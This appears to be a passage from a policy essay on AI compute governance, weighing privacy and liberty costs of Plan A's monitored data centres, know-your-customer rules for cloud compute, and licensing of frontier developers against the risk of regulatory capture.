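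Some readers called the plan a global panopticon. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, replied that the plan's chip rules resemble American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Drug factories and pharmacies already follow similar rules, and most people hardly notice. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th.

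Alexander's comparison works well for factories but less well for customers. He says that when a pharmacy sells a controlled drug, it records the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the drug rules do track named people. The closest equivalent for AI would be a record of who used a powerful model and for what, which is what defenders of privacy fear.

Alexander is more convincing about personal computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, so few individuals own one. According to the plan, someone would need to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If production of consumer hardware headed towards twice its present level, the plan would cap production with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. But he also expects production to reach that level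 in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, well within the period the plan covers.

His defence is mainly about chips, but the plan would also place factories that rely on AI in special economic zones with similar monitoring. AI research would become almost entirely open. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's principle: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." This openness weakens the argument that governing chips spares governments from watching researchers. It also makes the exposure of trade secrets, a risk of compute governance, one of the plan's aims.

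*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply by Kokotajlo's group to Krier's accusation of central planning, concedes that the plan involves governments more in AI than the status quo does. It calls this a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly. It also describes tradable permits as the most libertarian way to regulate. Permits let companies decide who uses the allowance, but governments still choose its size.

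### Who could read the conversations

A more serious objection, which one critic pointed out, is that the plan would put almost all AI use in monitored data centres, where governments could physically tap prompts and answers in readable form. In the plan's forecast, AI runs most of the economy by then. People would use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read their prompts and answers would have access to nearly everything.

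The plan does include zero data retention, a policy under which providers don't store prompts and answers. The critic reports three worldwide limits, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip):

- Consumer services with zero data retention could use up to 100,000.
- Services with "probabilistic" zero retention, presumably meaning that the provider keeps only a sample, could use up to 100 million.
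- Services without zero retention could use up to 100 billion.

If companies used all three allowances in full, 99.9% of the compute would have no such protection. The scenario's cap on compute allows a partial check of these figures. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States may have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and the participating countries limit growth to fourfold a year. At that rate the American total would pass 100 billion between 2034 and 2035, so the largest figure fits the scale of the plan. The cap doesn't show how the plan divides compute between the tiers, but Kokotajlo's reply to the critic gives some indirect support. He didn't dispute the figures and said the plan would still work with a much larger share of zero-retention use.

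However, a share of compute doesn't equal the same share of conversations. Divided among eight billion people, 100,000 chips give each person about one chip-second a day. A small model with 10 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier, one chip-second yields at most 20,000 tokens, more than most people would read in a day of chatting. A model that uses a trillion parameters at once would yield about 200 tokens, or a paragraph or two. The middle tier adds about 18 minutes of one chip's time per person.

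So Alexander's claim that consumers would get zero data retention is compatible with the critic's claim that almost everything important would happen without it. The charity could use the protected tier to draft a letter, but it would probably have to go outside that tier for a strong model to work through hundreds of case files.

Alexander also argues that monitoring of conversations already exists. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander thinks zero data retention under Plan A would be an improvement. It might be for consumers, but a company's records also differ from a government wiretap, because OpenAI could choose not to tell the police what it knew. Even someone who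 thinks OpenAI chose badly may not want the state to make that choice.

The critic's best point is that the plan has nothing to make the United States and China respect zero data retention that is comparable to its elaborate arrangements for keeping them in the chip agreement, which include the power of each to disable the other's compute. If China secretly trains a dangerous model, it threatens the United States, which can retaliate. But neither government has a reason to punish the other if both read their own citizens' prompts, and the citizens cannot disable the compute themselves.

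Kokotajlo answered that the alternatives would be worse. Without Plan A, he expects fewer companies and countries to have frontier AI and the public to know less about how developers train and regulate it, which would make abuse easier. He accepts that surveillance would clearly be less frightening only under a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. When the critic worried that governments might adopt the plan and then drop its privacy protections, Kokotajlo replied that the same could happen to any plan.

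Another participant went further, arguing that every plan that spreads power has a similar version that leaves power with whoever carries it out, and that those people will usually prefer the second version. Kokotajlo answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much better than a single dictator. That is true, but an anti-authoritarian would still want to know who could stop those governments from cooperating against their own citizens. Some of the privacy technology also doesn't exist yet. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, list privacy-preserving auditing tools among the things he wants engineers to build.

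The comparison is more persuasive to people who expect superintelligence around 2030, because they should compare Plan A with a world in which a few companies or one government control it. People who don't expect that will compare Plan A with the present, in which American authorities generally need a legal reason to demand stored conversations from a company. For them, a tap would be a large loss of privacy with little in return.

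### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Alexander says this would be a real loss of freedom but has nothing to do with surveillance, because nobody would search computers for existing models. He also doubts that many companies would have kept releasing open-weight models, since a leading one already costs more than $100 million to train and companies may not want to give away one that costs $10 billion.

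He is right about searches, but the ban still affects surveillance. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send its prompts to anyone. If the best models are available only in monitored data centres, the charity has to choose between privacy and quality, and the gap in quality grows as its own model ages.

Defenders of the plan reply that very few people run models at home. The critic answers that small companies also use open-weight models to offer private services, and compares these models to strong encryption. Most people never think about encryption, but they benefit because they could switch to it, and because it is common enough that using it doesn't attract suspicion. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on a fair number of people running open-weight models, as many already use encryption.

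Plan A would ban open-weight models and require research to be published instead. Any company with enough compute could use the published methods to build a comparable model, and the authors expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. They also argue that training code and data are easier to audit than a model's parameters. Some readers of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* disagreed, and one of the authors conceded that most of the training data would sit in a closed database that only AI systems could examine in full. Alexander is less confident than the authors because a government could adopt the ban and leave out the duty to publish research.

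Kokotajlo replied to the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. Another reader objected that terrorists would then use open-weight models to engineer pandemics. The plan's side replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. A privacy advocate who wants to keep open-weight models therefore needs those defences to work, and may have to support public spending on them well before 2030.

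## Whom do know-your-customer rules for computing power catch, and at what cost?

A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours each customer uses, because it charges for them, but it may not know who the customer is. Someone with an email address and a credit card can often rent a server within minutes, and a company that rents thousands of chips may not want to disclose its owners. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires the provider to find out. How much privacy customers lose depends mostly on how many of them the rule covers. Proposals range from covering a handful of AI developers to covering everyone who rents an American server.

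### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a detailed know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft had already called for KYC checks, and in January 2021 President Trump had ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers.

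Suppose a start-up wants to rent the 29,000 chips from the earlier example. Under the scheme, the government sets a threshold in total operations, at first roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The provider can convert the chip-hours on its bills into operations, so it doesn't have to look at its customers' data. It also sets warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, in case a smaller customer grows towards it. The start-up will obviously cross the threshold, so the provider checks the start-up's identity before renting it any chips.

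The start-up gives the provider proof of incorporation, its tax number and a list of its directors. It also gives the name, date of birth, home address and identity number of everyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and says in general terms what it wants the chips for. The provider checks this against official registers and records its decision to accept or reject the company. It reports the start-up to the government only if the company matches a "high-risk" profile that officials have defined. Egan and Heim would also forbid providers to serve companies on the Entity List, an American export blacklist, without a licence. Officials could order a provider to cut off a customer who broke the scheme's rules.

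The identity check exposes the details of perhaps a few dozen people, most of whom have already given them to a bank. The high-risk profile is more worrying. Egan and Heim suggest that it could include companies whose senior managers are affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. A start-up whose chief scientist also teaches at a Chinese university could match the profile without having done anything wrong. They also suggest, as a factor, a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models, which would apply to any company trying to overtake the rest.

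Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing power than the threshold and a few use far more. They leave open whether the scheme should also cover companies that train models on their own chips. If it doesn't, the richest developers can avoid it by building their own data centres.

### The 2024 draft

The Department of Commerce's draft rule of January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), reached much further and set no minimum size for the identity check. American providers would have had to collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every customer, including Americans and people on free trials. They would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer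 or owned a quarter of it.

Mayer Brown (2024) compared this part of the draft to the identification programmes banks have long had. The part about AI, which Lu criticised, would have made providers report foreign customers they knew, or had good reason to believe, were training models that could help with hacking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the definition of such models might cover every sufficiently large one, since the draft let the Secretary of Commerce set the technical limits later. The Secretary could also have restricted accounts for people in an entire country if enough of its residents used American servers for hacking.

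The draft included some protections. The Bureau left out national identity numbers as too burdensome, and providers would have needed a redress process for lawful customers who failed the check. The Bureau also asked whether providers should have to delete Americans' data securely.

The main practical objections had already appeared in twenty-one comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Some commenters said skilled hackers would get round identity checks, and most expected substantial costs. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. But many supported broad record keeping, and many wanted the police to have easier access to the records of companies that register website names.

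A civil libertarian's strongest objection is the loss of anonymity. In 1995 the US Supreme Court upheld an Ohio woman's right to hand out political leaflets without signing them. A dissident abroad who rents a small American server to publish a newspaper is doing something similar, although American courts might not extend that right to foreigners abroad. Under the draft she would have had to prove her identity to a company whose records her own government might steal. She could be worse off even if an honest provider and a careful American agency both followed the rule.

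The Bureau took comments until the end of April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which was the basis for the part about AI. The identity checks rested on an order Trump himself issued in 2021, so his administration could still have completed them.

### The export rules of 2026

In 2026 the United States put KYC duties into its export rules instead. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) allowed officials to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where they had previously presumed refusal. The exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter must also list remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent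 American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

This condition asks a Chinese company to turn away customers whom Washington has blacklisted but Beijing may favour, and American officials would struggle to check whether it does. The condition has hardly been tested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the chips that officials approved had shipped by May, and that Nvidia said it had since halted shipments. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year to add only 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but it can't include screening customers.

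Washington's interim rule of 16 November 2026 targets Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. A data centre that starts serving covered companies after it has received its chips also needs a licence. The term "Super Intelligence" appears in the rule only because a presidential order substituted it for "artificial intelligence".

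The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a calculation by TechCrunch, equates this with the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips. At the speed used earlier, 750 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Renting them for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs about $15 million. The rule therefore covers many companies that have far too little computing power to train a frontier model, though the legal charity, with its eight chips, falls far below the limit.

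Law firms disagree about what happens when a data centre won't say who its customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells suppliers that the government will presume they know of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the silence a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, which leaves an honest supplier a way to proceed. Either reading gives data centres a strong reason to ask more questions, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that operators may need to know about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity.

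An exemption could increase this pressure. The rule does not require a licence for computing used only to recommend products or posts, as online shops and social media do, but someone has to establish that the chips are doing nothing else. A rule that starts with ownership can thus lead a provider to investigate what kind of work its customers run, and classical liberals begin to object at that point.

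They also object to how the government made the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, and says that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited renting such capacity to Chinese companies since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Hayek wanted people to know the rules before they acted, and companies that relied on the Bureau's earlier advice did not have that chance. The rule also took effect on 19 November, two months before the public comment period ends.

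The rule depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, whereas Egan and Heim's profile is meant to identify suspicious behaviour. A supplier needs a licence to serve a Chinese company that runs a translation service, but not to serve a reckless developer with headquarters in Canada. This is easier to administer than a test of intentions and harder for officials to abuse against a particular company, but it treats thousands of companies as dangerous because of where their parent company is.

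Knowing who a customer is may also achieve little. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer while facing allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce put the company on the Entity List only in late November 2026, although officials had known its name all along.

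### What banks have found

American banks have had reporting duties since the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce them for more than a decade, and most banks did not comply. Egan and Heim describe a sharp rise in both reports and evasion after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers who wanted to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000 split them into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

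The system has become expensive, and authorities intercept very little criminal money. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on preventing financial crime in 2022, though this covers more than identity checks. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Ronald Pol, 2020) puts the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. They also leave out any crimes that the rules deter and the help that bank records give detectives in other cases.

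Know-your-customer rules can harm lawful customers. A bank can pay a heavy fine for serving one criminal, but loses little by closing the account of a small customer who is hard to check. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of Somali money-transfer companies after pressure from regulators. Families in Somalia depended on that money for food. A survey by the Charity & Security Network (2017) found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had banking problems such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. Under a rule like the 2024 draft, cloud providers would have a similar reason to drop small foreign customers.

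The comparison with banking is less damaging to a scheme for very large users. A payment can be over in seconds, but the training run takes a hundred days, and the provider can stop it at any point. Training runs are also harder to split up than deposits, because developers want thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But compute is harder to police in two other respects. Banks have some idea how money launderers behave because they have seen many thousands of them, while nobody has a comparable record of companies training catastrophic models. And although stopping 90% of money laundering would be a triumph, missing one catastrophic training run in ten could be a disaster.

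### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when malicious customers are rare. Suppose a provider's check flags 90% of malicious customers and 1% of lawful ones. The numbers of malicious customers below are invented.

| | All customers | Very large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious customers | 10 | 2 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 1.8 on average |
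| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 0.09% | about 15% |

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ because 1 in 500 very large customers is malicious, compared with 1 in 100,000 customers overall. For 15% of its flags to be correct among a million customers, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.005%.

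Most of the alerts that banks review seem to lead to no follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported in 2018 that a sample of them had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held across the whole sample, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

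Even at a 15% success rate, most flagged customers are innocent, so a flag alone shouldn't be enough to cut anyone off. But with about 12 flags, an investigator can spend a week on each. If the investigator catches 90% of the malicious customers flagged and wrongly condemns 5% of the lawful ones, about three-quarters of those condemned will be malicious. Investigating 10,000 flags the same way would take one person almost two centuries and would condemn about 500 lawful customers along with 8 malicious ones.

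A high threshold reduces the proportion of alarms that are false only if malicious customers are more common among large customers than small ones. Otherwise, it reduces only the number of false alarms. That assumption is reasonable for training frontier models, which small customers can't do, but not for hacking, since a hacker may need only one rented server. The 2024 draft dealt with both dangers, and its identity checks had to cover small customers because of the hackers. A government that wants to monitor frontier training doesn't need to include small customers in its checks.

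The high threshold also misses some malicious customers. If the whole population has ten, including the two very large ones, a rule confined to large customers never checks the other eight. That is acceptable while those eight can do only limited damage, but better algorithms will push officials to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim say the threshold could also rise if society gets better at managing the risks of AI. But an official who raises it will take the blame if a smaller customer then causes a disaster, while few people will notice the false alarms she prevented.

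## Does licensing protect the public or the companies that already lead?

A licensing rule makes a start-up wait for an official's permission before it trains a model, whereas a know-your-customer rule lets it start once its cloud provider has confirmed its identity. Licensing therefore lets the government stop a dangerous model before it exists. It also gives established developers a reason to lobby, because a regulator who can refuse licences can keep their competitors out.

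### The case for permission in advance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models may need their own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. Once many people use a model, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly, because people copy, steal or publish them. A fine comes only after the harm, so the paper suggests that companies might need a licence before they widely deploy a frontier model, and possibly before they develop one.

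To get a deployment licence, a company would have to show that it met safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Similar controls on research already exist. Americans who build experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

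Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest AI activities, and thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also warn that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that officials could abuse it for narrow political ends, and that regulators who get their expertise from AI companies could come to favour those companies. The paper relied on industry expertise too, since several of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

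Some leading companies wanted licensing too. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president soon said something similar.

Calls for licensing became more urgent in 2026. An essay that Common Dreams published in the autumn argues that Congress should bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The licence would require independent tests before deployment and let the government pause training. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and can't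 cancel about 80% of it, so the essay predicts that shareholders would fight any pause. It says the licence "must not become a lever for any administration to extract favors", but doesn't explain how to prevent that.

### How regulation comes to serve the regulated

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each of five companies while costing each of their customers a few dollars a year, so the companies hire lobbyists and most of the customers never hear about the rule. The standard example is American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could run an airline between states and admitted no new major airline from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

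Licensing can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, argues that large companies can more easily pay for a licence and negotiate good terms. How much this matters for AI depends on the compute threshold. Suppose an application costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff, whatever the size of the company. That would add about 5% to the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run at the earlier estimate of $200 million, but more than 50% to the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run at $19 million.

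Delay could cost a company more than the application. At $2.35 per chip per hour, renting 29,000 chips costs about $49 million a month. A start-up with no other use for them pays that every month until an official decides, while an established developer can use its chips to serve existing customers. Unclear standards make the wait harder to plan for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that under the informal approvals that began in June 2026, "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

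Capture can also come from a shortage of knowledge, without any bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, who in AI come mainly from the dominant companies. If the people who write a safety standard all learned to test models at the same two companies, the standard will probably resemble those companies' tests. A rival that builds its models differently may then have to spend months proving that they are safe in a way the standard's writers didn't anticipate.

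Officials may also go easy on companies they hope to join. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating people between posts and requiring a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they regulated. But a long waiting period may deter the few experts the agency most needs.

Groups other than the leading AI companies could also capture a regulator. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that AI threatens lawyers, universities, the healthcare industry, media companies and many other established groups. These groups could press a central regulator to protect their incomes, and the public might lose cheap legal or medical advice without becoming any safer.

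### What would count as proof

It is easy to accuse a regulator of capture and hard to show it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that anyone who claims capture ought to show three things:

- a standard of the public interest that someone could argue against and show to be mistaken
- a shift in policy away from that standard and towards what the industry wants
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

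They criticise Stigler for inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it, since every rule benefits somebody. They also re-examine an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that supervised railways. Olney expected the commission to take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, Altman's request for a licensing agency shows that a leading company wanted licensing, but not why, or whose interests the agency would have served.

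Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or entirely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, although the industry has made it worse. They report that the agencies studied in their book, including the Food and Drug Administration, showed limited capture. If that is typical, the risk of capture is a reason to design a licence carefully rather than reject it.

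A libertarian can reply that companies rarely write down that they intend to capture a regulator. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases, though they think false accusations are more common. The standard also suits existing agencies better than proposed ones, because nobody can show a shift in policy before there is a policy. Someone who thinks the state must justify each new power will want evidence that a proposed agency could resist capture, and the record of other agencies can supply only part of it.

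### What AI policy experts have seen

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of regulatory capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, mostly with people in research, think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

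| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that this concern applied. One said developers weren't trying to build barriers because they hadn't yet succeeded commercially. The other said that worrying about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees didn't think American policy was captured at the time, though many were concerned about industry's influence.

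Some of their examples concerned people moving between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in America, but some expected more of them once there were rules to enforce.

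Seventeen interviews can't establish how common capture is, and the counts show which channels experts noticed, not how well each worked. One of the two reasons for doubting that companies want barriers is also weaker now, since a developer worth $2 trillion has a market to protect. The other reason still matters for models trained with 10²⁶ operations, because the computing costs far more than the paperwork.

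A later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), used news coverage instead of interviews, looking for corporate influence in articles published around major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 established patterns of this influence and compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence of what companies tried to do, but weaker evidence of whether policy would have been different without those efforts, which Carpenter and Moss would also want to know.

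If Wei and colleagues' interviewees are right, the greater danger is an agency that approves almost everything. A libertarian would find that agency no better, because small companies would still have to pay to apply and the public would trust a licence that meant very little.

### Would a licence stop anyone dangerous?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, the government would have to watch more and more data centres as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. If a $200 million training run became cheaper at the same rate, matching its result would cost about $4.5 million after seven years. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing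 would delay such developers by a few years at most.

They also argue that licensing would increase the risks from AI by leaving only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps that rely on one model share its security flaws. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere. A few companies would also decide what their models may discuss. This should worry an anti-authoritarian, because a government that can withhold their licences could influence those decisions.

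Critics have replied that a rule nobody can enforce shouldn't be able to stifle competition, but it can if honest start-ups obey it and criminals ignore it. Another reply is that a delay of a few years is worth having if people use it to build defences. The most advanced models will also stay expensive, as Heim and colleagues argued, but relying on that assumes that older models aren't dangerous enough to need a licence, or that defences against them already exist.

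Defining the product might be as hard as finding the people who make it. Carpenter (2024) concluded that simply copying the American drug approval system would work badly for frontier models. A developer can keep changing a model after it is approved, whereas a pill stays the same. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and some might also affect people who don't use the product.

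Licensing would be especially restrictive for open-weight models. If a model poses severe risks but also has safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues would allow deployment with safeguards such as identity checks on users, limits on modification and close monitoring. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a deployed model quickly. A company that has published a model's parameters can do none of this. A licence on these terms would therefore stop companies from publishing such a model's parameters, even without an explicit ban like Plan A's.

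Supporters see this as a strength of licensing, since nobody can recall a published model. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and non-profits build and examine advanced models in the open, so that more people can find flaws. A follower of Nozick would also oppose a ban on publication if the only danger came from later misuse. American courts might give developers some protection, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment wouldn't rule out regulation.

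A company that sells access to its AI models gains if the law stops rivals from giving theirs away. But some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act with a broad exemption for open-source models. Since companies have interests on both sides, knowing who profits doesn't show whether the rule or the exemption serves the public.

### The licences to sell chips to China

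Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, wanted the government to grant export licences more freely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had grown close to President Trump and lobbied for months to sell to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the January rule followed.

By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. If the chips are about as fast as an H100, 880,000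 of them could run thirty of the 29,000-chip training runs at once, but none had shipped by May.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Huang lobbied for the sales and policy moved in the direction he wanted. But Trump may have had his own reasons for allowing them. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will remain dependent on them, and Trump said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. Someone who thinks those benefits outweigh the extra computing power in China won't think the policy departed from the public interest.

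A department spokesman answered critics by saying it had followed proper procedure in its investigation of Megaspeed. That doesn't explain why the department approved particular Chinese buyers. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but the investigation isn't evidence that they did.

Even if the industry did distort these decisions, the capture looks weak rather than strong, because someone who wants fewer chips in China is still better off with the licences than without them. Without export rules, Nvidia could have sold as many chips as it liked to any Chinese buyer, with no independent tests and no limit on its share of sales. A libertarian would point out that a company has a strong incentive to court officials whose approval is worth billions of dollars. The public did not learn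 how many chips the department had approved until 19 November, six months after the date of the figures, when the chairman of a House committee released the licensing records.

### Other ways to regulate the same companies

A government that wants to supervise frontier developers without issuing a licence for each model has several options.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large companies rather than particular models, for example with a rule for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think thresholds based on training operations go out of date too quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A rule that applied only once a model showed dangerous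 capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

A billion-dollar spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. Large developers might split their spending among subsidiaries, but regulators of banks and employers already treat closely linked companies as one. It would be harder to prevent companies from using their expertise to capture the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so the regulator would spend all its time with a few companies and might have few other places to recruit. The rule also wouldn't cover a small developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that, and warn that strict controls on who may possess such models would seriously threaten personal liberty. Their proposal also leaves open what the companies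 must do, which could range from publishing reports to obtaining licences like those for nuclear plants.

Private auditors could do some of the checking instead. California's 2026 laws provide for state-recognised auditors, while Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. In Ball's framework, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that outside audits under government oversight would let officials verify companies' claims without greatly enlarging the state. This approach should appeal to people who want developers checked but distrust a powerful agency.

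Private auditors have a reason to be lenient, because they usually want their clients to hire them again. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A mandatory audit stops a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but the developer may still pick a lenient auditor.

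Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and sometimes rechecked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Copying this for AI would be harder because there are far fewer qualified auditors, and many of them may have worked for the developers.

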